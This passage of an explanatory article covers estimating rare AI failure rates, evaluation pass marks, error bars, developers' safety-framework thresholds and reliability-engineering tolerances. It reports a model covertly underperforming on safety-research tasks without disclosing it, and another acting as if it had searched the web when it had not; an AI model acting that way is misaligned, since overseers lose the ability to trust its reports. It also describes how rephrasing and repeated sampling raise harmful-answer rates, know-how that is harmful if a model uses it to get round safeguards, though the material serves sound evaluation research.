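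Failures can also be concentrated in time, which makes a yearly average a poor guide to the risk. If a self-driving system fails only in freezing fog, every car in a foggy region may fail on the same morning, when the emergency services are least able to cope.

### Users who look for failures

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one input in a million always causes a failure. An ordinary user will almost never send such an input, but someone who has found one can send it every time and share it with others. For these users the failure rate is close to 100%, even though the one-in-a-million limit still holds for random inputs.

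Alternatively, every input may have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure because the model's output is partly random. A determined user then needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of causing a failure.

Real models fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, without using tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

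An automated judge labelled these answers, and its mistakes also add up with repetition. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of requests. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain.

The wording of a request also affects how often it succeeds. The team had another model produce 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request and estimated which one was most likely to succeed. In a check on 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests when each was tried 100 times in its original wording. With the paraphrase estimated to be riskiest, the figure was 61%. A user who tries different phrasings is therefore much more likely to succeed than the rate for one phrasing suggests.

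A statistical limit on the failure rate covers the whole test distribution, but only for users who draw inputs from it at random. A robustness certificate holds within its radius whether chance or an attacker picks the input, though an attacker can still go outside the radius. With randomized smoothing, an attacker who submits thousands of images may also find one whose certificate is false because of unlucky sampling.

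### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer who has run 1,000 tests may want to know what will happen in 100,000 uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if it has not caused one yet. Their method forecasts that chance for the riskiest of n future queries:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability q that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
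2. Convert q into a score, s = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries that score at least s) = a·s + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

In a simple case, the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has a probability q of causing a failure of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a q of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with this tenfold step, and on a straight line it halves again with each further one, giving 10⁻² for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. So from a test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong, we would predict that the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 will cause a failure one time in ten.

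The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail, the few queries with the highest risk. Extreme value theory shows that under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces the line. They justify this partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so it is a reasonable guess that needs testing.

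Experiments tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, a query's risk, q, was the probability that the model would respond with one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate.

The straight-line method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by a factor of over 200. The straight-line method forecast too low a risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it can make an unsafe model look safe.

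In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. No experiment increased the scale more than a thousandfold, and the future queries always came from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model.

The method can't predict a failure that has no warning signs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains a phrase that occurs once in 50,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries will probably not include the phrase, so the ten highest scores won't reflect the failure.

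### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues address a narrower problem, which is to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one given query. They use importance sampling. Instead of waiting for the target model to produce a rare answer, they sample from an altered version that produces harmful answers often, then correct for the difference. The estimate from k samples is

(1/k) · Σ h(y) · P_target(y) / P_altered(y),

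where h(y) is 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares how likely the two models are to give that answer.

Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each appearance in the altered model's samples then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 250 times, which adds up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. With 500 samples from the target model, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing the answer.

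The team created the altered model by changing the target's internal activity so that it refused less often, and by blending its behaviour with the original's to keep the two similar. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

That comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per query, enough for a one-in-10,000 failure to appear about once. It therefore supports estimates around that level but not ones far below it, and some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

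The main assumption is that the altered model can produce every kind of harmful answer that the target can, and in practice it must produce each kind often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the target also gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 times, but the altered model gives it only once in a million. The 500 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will stay near 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is eleven times as high, with no sign of the error in the sample. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

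Angell and colleagues use the risks they estimated for a sample of queries to predict the risks of untested ones. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. This method assumes no particular shape for the tail, so it can't predict a query riskier than the worst one tested. Extrapolation in the style of Jones and colleagues could predict such queries, and importance sampling could give it better probabilities than those of a single chosen sentence.

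*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to study rare, severe failures using only a model's answers, which is useful because outside researchers often can't get its weights. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, explores similar prompts, and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. This works when searching near prompts that cause mild failures leads to prompts that cause severe ones, as it did for the excessively long or repetitive answers in the team's tests. The prompts come from an artificial source, and the team warns that the results do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

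### Why use an estimate instead of a bound

Unlike a PAC bound, these estimates have no stated probability of being wrong, because their accuracy depends on a part of the distribution that the sample barely covers.

Estimates of a failure rate can still be more useful than an upper bound. Suppose two models each pass 3,000 tests, so both have an upper bound of 0.1%. If one actually fails once in 10,000 uses and the other once in 10 million, then over a billion uses the first will fail about 100,000 times and the second about 100 times. The bound is the same for both models, but estimates of their failure rates would show which is safer even if each were wrong by a factor of ten.

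A high estimate from importance sampling is also stronger evidence than a low one. Researchers can check that the answers behind a high estimate are harmful, but a low estimate may only mean that the altered model did not produce the relevant harmful answers. It therefore makes sense to delay a release because of a high estimate, but not to approve one because of a low estimate alone.

Developers can learn how far to trust their forecasts by comparing them with what happens after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed real conversations, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Across several releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use.

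The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The real figure was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been that the simulated tools and settings differed from the real ones, which the team can partly fix. The problem of scale is harder to fix, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

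## Pass marks in evaluations of AI models

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs a pass mark, the minimum acceptable score, as well as an estimate of the model's failure rate. If the mark is 95 out of 100, the developer releases a model that scores 95 and sends one that scores 94 back for more training, although the two may behave almost identically.

### When a high score is bad news

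To test a model's safety, a tester might send it 500 requests for help with crimes and count the refusals, so a high score counts in the model's favour. The reverse is true in a dangerous-capability test, where the tester might ask the model to break into a simulated company network. If the model succeeds often enough, the developer has to add safeguards, such as a filter on its answers or tighter security for its weights.

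A mark that is too high therefore makes a safety test too strict but a capability test too lenient.

| | Safety test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a mark | refuses 95% of harmful requests | solves 50% of hacking tasks |
| Score reaches the mark | developer may release the model | developer must add safeguards |
| Mark too low | an unsafe model passes | a harmless model triggers safeguards |
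| Mark too high | a safe model fails | a dangerous model goes without safeguards |

Scoring mistakes also have opposite effects on the two kinds of test. If a grading program misses some of the model's successes, a safety test becomes stricter and a capability test becomes more lenient.

### How often a test passes the wrong model

Suppose a developer accepts a failure rate of 1% and passes any model that fails on at most 1% of the test items. One model's true failure rate is 2%, twice the limit. On a test of 100 independent items it passes if it fails on none or one, which has a probability of

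0.98¹⁰⁰ + 100 · 0.02 · 0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 0.13 + 0.27 = 0.40.

The test therefore passes this model about 40% of the time. With 500 items, the mark allows five failures but the model fails ten items on average, so the chance of a false pass drops to about 6.5%. The table gives the chance of passing for other failure rates and for a stricter mark that allows only one failure in 500.

| True failure rate | 100 items, at most 1 failure | 500 items, at most 5 failures | 500 items, at most 1 failure |
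|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 96% | 29% |
| 1% | 74% | 62% | 4% |
| 2% | 40% | 6.5% | 0.05% |
| 4% | 9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The stricter mark works like the guard band a laboratory adds to allow for an inaccurate gauge. It almost never passes a model that exceeds the limit, but it also rejects 71% of models that are twice as good as they need to be. To pass 95% of those models and only 5% of models at the limit, the tester needs about 3,000 items.

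Capability tests often have few tasks, so a model can score below a threshold by chance. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model solves at least half of 20 hacking tasks, and the model solves such tasks 60% of the time. It will solve fewer than ten about one time in eight, and the developer will then release it without the safeguards.

### Error bars

A tester can show this uncertainty by putting an error bar around the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to do this for language models. The method treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger collection of questions that the tester could have asked. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

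√(s(1 − s)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side. A model that solves 140 of 200 tasks scores 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and an interval from about 64% to 76%.

If the mark for extra safeguards is 75%, the score is below it but the upper end of the interval is above it, so a cautious developer would add the safeguards. In a safety test, where high scores are good, the developer would instead compare the lower end of the interval with the mark.

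The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about the same passage of text. Miller's remedy is to calculate the standard error from groups of related questions, called clusters. For each question, the tester takes the difference between its score and the average score. The tester then adds up these differences within each cluster, and

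SE² = (1/n²) · Σ (sum of the differences in a cluster)²,

where the outer sum runs over all clusters. If the questions in a cluster tend to go right or wrong together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, so the standard error grows. Suppose the 200 tasks above consist of 40 clusters of five, and the model always solves all five or none. The standard error then rises from 3.2 to 7.2 points, and the interval runs from about 56% to 84%.

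Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employs Miller, has found that clustering can more than triple the standard error on popular tests. If the standard error triples, 500 questions give only as much precision as about 56 independent ones.

Clusters also raise the chance of a false pass. If the 500-item safety test consists of 100 scenarios, each worded in five ways that the model handles alike, the model with a 2% failure rate passes 40% of the time, as it would on the 100-item test.

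Error bars can be too short even when the questions are independent. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the formula for tests with thousands of items, but found that it usually greatly understates the uncertainty on small, specialised tests.

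If a model fails one of 100 items, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of −1% to 3% for its failure rate, but the upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 5.4%.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors, for error bars* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test, and notes that developers often do not label what their error bars represent. A bar that extends one standard error either side of the estimate covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who takes it for a 95% interval will be too confident that a model has met a pass mark.

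### Several attempts at each item

A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticizes testers for often treating models as if they always gave the same output. A tester who runs each task several times has to choose how to combine the results, and that choice can determine whether the model passes.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt. Its average score is 10%, but it scores 65% if the tester gives it ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds. If the pass mark is 50%, only the second scoring method triggers safeguards. That method is better if an attacker can try repeatedly and see when an attack has worked.

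A safety test can score each attempt separately or require the model to behave well on every attempt at a request. With a pass mark of 95%, a model that refuses each harmful request 99% of the time passes if the tester scores attempts separately. If the tester makes each request ten times and the attempts are independent, the model refuses all ten times for only about 90% of the requests, so it fails under the stricter rule.

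Running each task in an evaluation more times is not a substitute for adding more tasks. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each task, running each one ten times makes the average score much more precise. But if it always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new tasks.

### The success rate behind a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

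At a higher success rate, such as 80%, the same model has a shorter horizon. How much shorter depends on how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The table compares two hypothetical models that both have a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The steady model's odds of success double each time the task's length halves, while the erratic model's odds double each time the length falls to a quarter.

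| Success rate | Odds of success | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 6.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 16 minutes | 10 seconds |

The required success rate can change which model looks more capable. If the steady model's 50% horizon were 20 hours, it would rank below the erratic model at 50% but above it at 80%, where the steady model's horizon would be 5 hours and the erratic model's 1.7 hours.

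The right success rate depends on the decision. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a high rate, and a headline figure based on 50% success makes the agent look more dependable than it is. For a dangerous capability, even 50% may be too high. An attacker who can retry may need only one success in twenty attempts, so a pass mark based on the 80% horizon would be lenient.

### Tests that cannot rule out a capability

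A capability test gives an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. If the model solves nearly all of them, the test is saturated, and the score gives only a lower bound.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on past trends, the model's mistakes on difficult tasks and a little extra information from Anthropic.

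A low score doesn't show the limit of a model's ability if the model held back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks looked like safety research, against about 16% when matched tasks looked like capabilities research. OpenAI also reported that the model did not disclose its weaker effort.

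### Thresholds in the developers' frameworks

The largest developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The capability thresholds in these frameworks serve as pass marks, but few are stated as test scores.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

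Anthropic defines a doubling of progress as two years' progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is 9×, and doubled progress means 9², or 81×. Anthropic compares progress with both the pace it would expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

For other developers, the most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. The table includes thresholds that the paper quotes from the frameworks as they stood then.

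| Developer | Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI research | replaces all research staff within a factor of five in cost, or progress doubles |
| Anthropic, 2026 | known chemical and biological weapons | can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI self-improvement | one model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
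| Google DeepMind, 2025 | critical capability levels in general | "heightened risk of severe harm" |

Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for the acceleration of AI research. At OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal pace, a year would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000×, based on Anthropic's example figures. Tripling the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI uses several tiers, so it could require safeguards earlier, at a lower tier.

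Most thresholds have no number. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were common. No developer set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as blocking at least 99% of attacks. A developer can therefore announce that a model has crossed a capability threshold and that the safeguards are adequate without giving outsiders a figure to check.

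Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median across all twelve companies was 18%. These scores measure the companies' written commitments, not how well they manage risk. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

### Marks that moved

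Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because it publishes a record of its policy changes and the reasons for them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its original policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. It also dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and the thresholds, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right size for the buffer.

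The same revision downgraded the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Reaching that threshold would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level the company first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards. But the revision also added a threshold for AI research.

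Anthropic went further in its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, which calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It describes fixed lists of controls as overly rigid. Anthropic had previously defined the safeguards for early levels in detail but left later ones mostly blank, explaining that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a standard built on flexibility and strong arguments, which the company can change at any time, ultimately depends on trust. Stelling and colleagues make a related point about the whole industry. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakening of the standard unless the company records and justifies its changes.

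Anthropic is right that a bad fixed test can be worse than informed judgment. A saturated test would trigger safeguards for every new model, even harmless ones, and a test of the wrong skill would miss a dangerous model. But a fixed mark also limits the people who set it, who may have commercial reasons to want a particular result once a model is ready. If they can change the mark, a published record of changes lets others question their reasons but doesn't stop them from changing it.

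Anthropic adjusted its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under the July version, a steady or slowing pace of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, suppose human research alone would now produce progress at a third of the earlier pace, and AI tools restore the full pace. The tools have tripled the rate of progress, but the threshold has not been crossed.

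Anthropic's reason for the revision is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. This reason is coherent, but the revision came a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August risk report, and outsiders cannot tell from the record how close the models then were to meeting the old definition.

### A survey in place of a test

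By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model could automate research. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

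Five of the 16 participants initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. Anthropic concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the evidence inadequate for that conclusion. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

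The follow-up could also have made the survey more lenient. Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not answers that understated it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five employees, although it received only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, and in the first version of its review METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a "no". It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

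METR also questioned the threshold. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. A model could stay below the threshold and still create the danger the threshold was meant to detect.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. That conclusion was probably right, but the survey could not have established it.

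### What "low" means

A pass mark expressed only in words has no numerical scale. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post about the company's later report. Two readers can accept a rating of "low" and still disagree by a factor of fifty if one takes it to mean one in a thousand and the other takes it to mean one in twenty.

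Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had stated its acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers first need to produce far more concrete evidence.

Stating likelihoods in words also makes it hard to check how evidence adds up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe, undetected misalignment across many situations as "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims that such misalignment, or training having produced it, is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four claims may justify the stronger wording, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

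A model that is good at hiding its behaviour could make all four wrong at once. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may be able to hide more than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with "low" as METR's best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment. The word "low" can describe either a best guess or a confident upper limit, which differ in the same way as a model's observed failure rate and the top of its error bar.

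A model can also cross an early warning threshold while the risk from it is still low, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers had little chance to judge for themselves how close the models were to the threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR noted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

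## How to justify a tolerance

A pass mark of 95 out of 100 and a risk rating of "low" both allow some failures, and whoever sets such a tolerance should be able to explain why it is acceptable. People usually give one of five arguments that the tolerance is small enough. The table lists the premises of each.

| Ground | Premises |
|---|---|
| No difference | Nothing that matters changes within the tolerance. |
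| Acceptable harm | The tolerance allows harm up to a certain amount. That amount is acceptable. |
| No worse than a baseline | A system within the tolerance does no more harm than some existing system or state of the world. The harm from that baseline is acceptable. |
| Nothing tighter can be shown | Nobody can prove or test a smaller tolerance. A guarantee should require only what somebody can show. |
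| Convention | Others use this tolerance. What suits them suits this system. |

To justify a tolerance, an argument must show what the tolerance permits and why that is acceptable. The arguments from no difference and from acceptable harm do this if their premises are true. The argument from a baseline does this only if somebody has separately shown that the baseline is acceptable. The arguments from provability and convention don't address harm, so they can explain why people chose a number but can't justify it.

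### Differences that do not matter

Justifying a tolerance depends on where the limit lies as well as on the size of the tolerance. Suppose a rule requires a braking car to stop 50 cm short of an obstacle, with a tolerance of 1 cm. A car that stops 49.5 cm short harms nobody, so the tolerance needs no further justification. If the required clearance were zero, the same tolerance would allow a collision.

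The main weakness of justifying a tolerance by saying that small differences are harmless is that they can add up. If ten parts of a car's system each add a centimetre of error, the car can be 10 cm off. A developer might also lower a pass mark from 95 to 94 because one point doesn't matter, and repeat this at every release until the mark is 85.

The remedy is to set one tolerance for the whole system and divide it among the parts and releases. If the total still makes no difference to anyone, that is the best of the five grounds for a tolerance, because nobody has to accept any harm. But this ground needs evidence, and the evidence was mixed on whether people can see a change of 8/255 in a picture.

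### From acceptable harm to a failure limit

If failures do matter, a developer can work backwards from the harm that people will accept. Let N be the number of uses a year and A the acceptable average number of severe failures a year. The failure limit per use is then

p = A / N.

If a developer accepts one severe failure a year across a billion uses, the tolerated failure probability per use, p, is 10⁻⁹. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher takes about 3/p tests without a failure, or 3 billion. This is about three times the number of uses in a year, and the ratio stays the same for any number of yearly uses if the developer still accepts one failure a year.

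One failure a year is an average, so at p = 10⁻⁹ there is a 26% chance of two or more failures in any given year. If people will accept at most a 5% chance of any severe failure in a year, p must fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the number of clean tests needed rises to about 58 billion.

The acceptable harm also has to cover every way the system can fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US rocket launches. Regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these limits with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If a chatbot can fail severely in ten ways, and the limit is one failure a year across all of them, each way gets a p of only 10⁻¹⁰.

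Splitting the path to harm into steps can reduce the number of tests a developer needs, but only if testers provoke dangerous answers artificially. For example, severe harm occurs at most once in a billion uses if a model gives a dangerous answer at most once in a million uses and at most one in 1,000 of those answers leads to severe harm. Showing the first limit takes only 3 million tests without a dangerous answer. Showing the second takes about 3,000 dangerous answers that lead to no severe harm, and a model that gives one per million uses needs 3 billion uses to produce them. Testers can provoke these answers instead, but they then have to assume that provoked answers are as harmful as natural ones.

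The calculation takes the acceptable harm A as given. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose such a level by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying other industries, or, rarely, by weighing costs and benefits systematically. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public must not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, while a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

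Many industries add a rule called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Even when a risk is below the absolute limit, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

The most serious objection to this ground is that some harms may have no upper limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Infinite severity multiplied by any positive probability p is infinite, so no positive p would be small enough.

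This calculation doesn't help decide whether to release the model, because not releasing it also leaves some chance of catastrophe and would count as infinitely bad too. A society can instead limit the probability of a catastrophe directly, as regulators do for accidents that kill many people. How low to set that limit is an ethical question that can't be settled with the formula.

### Why tests cannot show such low rates

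US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. This rate makes sense as a limit on harm. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a system at this limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

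Testing cannot show that software meets a very small tolerance for failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years between failures. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

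Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and each later improvement takes longer. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

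Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a prior. If an observer has no initial view of a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

An observer who has watched a program run without failure can give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of another billion is about one in a million. Anyone who wants to be more confident must have had good reasons for confidence before the test.

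These waiting times are less of a problem for some AI systems. If a chatbot test takes ten seconds, 100,000 copies can complete 3 billion tests in three and a half days. For an agent whose tasks each take a day, the same number of copies would need 82 years to complete as many tests.

Even for the chatbot, a large number of runs is not enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which returns to the subject after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct.

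### What engineers use in place of tests

Engineers rely mainly on evidence about how a system was designed and built. Software standards prescribe stricter practices for more critical systems. Teams also change trusted designs in small steps, prove properties of a design, or run several versions of a program and choose the output by vote.

No single kind of evidence is strong enough to show a rate of 10⁻⁹. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems, all highly reliable. With no prior view of the method, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives a 1/12 chance (about 8%) that the next system won't be highly reliable. A proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

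Voting helps less than people expect, because programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and the designers won't learn from it that the system fails a thousand times as often as they think.

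Littlewood and Strigini write that combining all this evidence gives more confidence but still not enough. *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. It also reports that British regulators certified the Airbus A320 even though their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software.

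Careful engineering can still produce extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, which contained complex software and reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But the evidence for this came from using many copies over a long time, and a developer has no such evidence before the first release.

Ladkin (2005) concludes that engineers should stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies to a broader scepticism by arguing that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible because what tests can show depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article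 rejects any single numerical limit.

### When nothing tighter can be shown

A developer who can demonstrate only a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ shouldn't be held to that rate just because a lower one is hard to demonstrate. The tolerance should depend on how much harm the failures would cause. If the system runs a billion times a year, a rate of 10⁻⁵ means 10,000 failures, and the difficulty of testing doesn't make them any less harmful. The limits in the runway-landing proofs have the same flaw, because they reflect what the verifier could handle.

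Defenders of this ground can reply that an impossible standard would keep useful systems off the market. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately reliable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons also make mistakes. This is a good reason to allow the robot, but it relies on a comparison with a baseline, so it would be just as good if a tighter limit were easy to prove.

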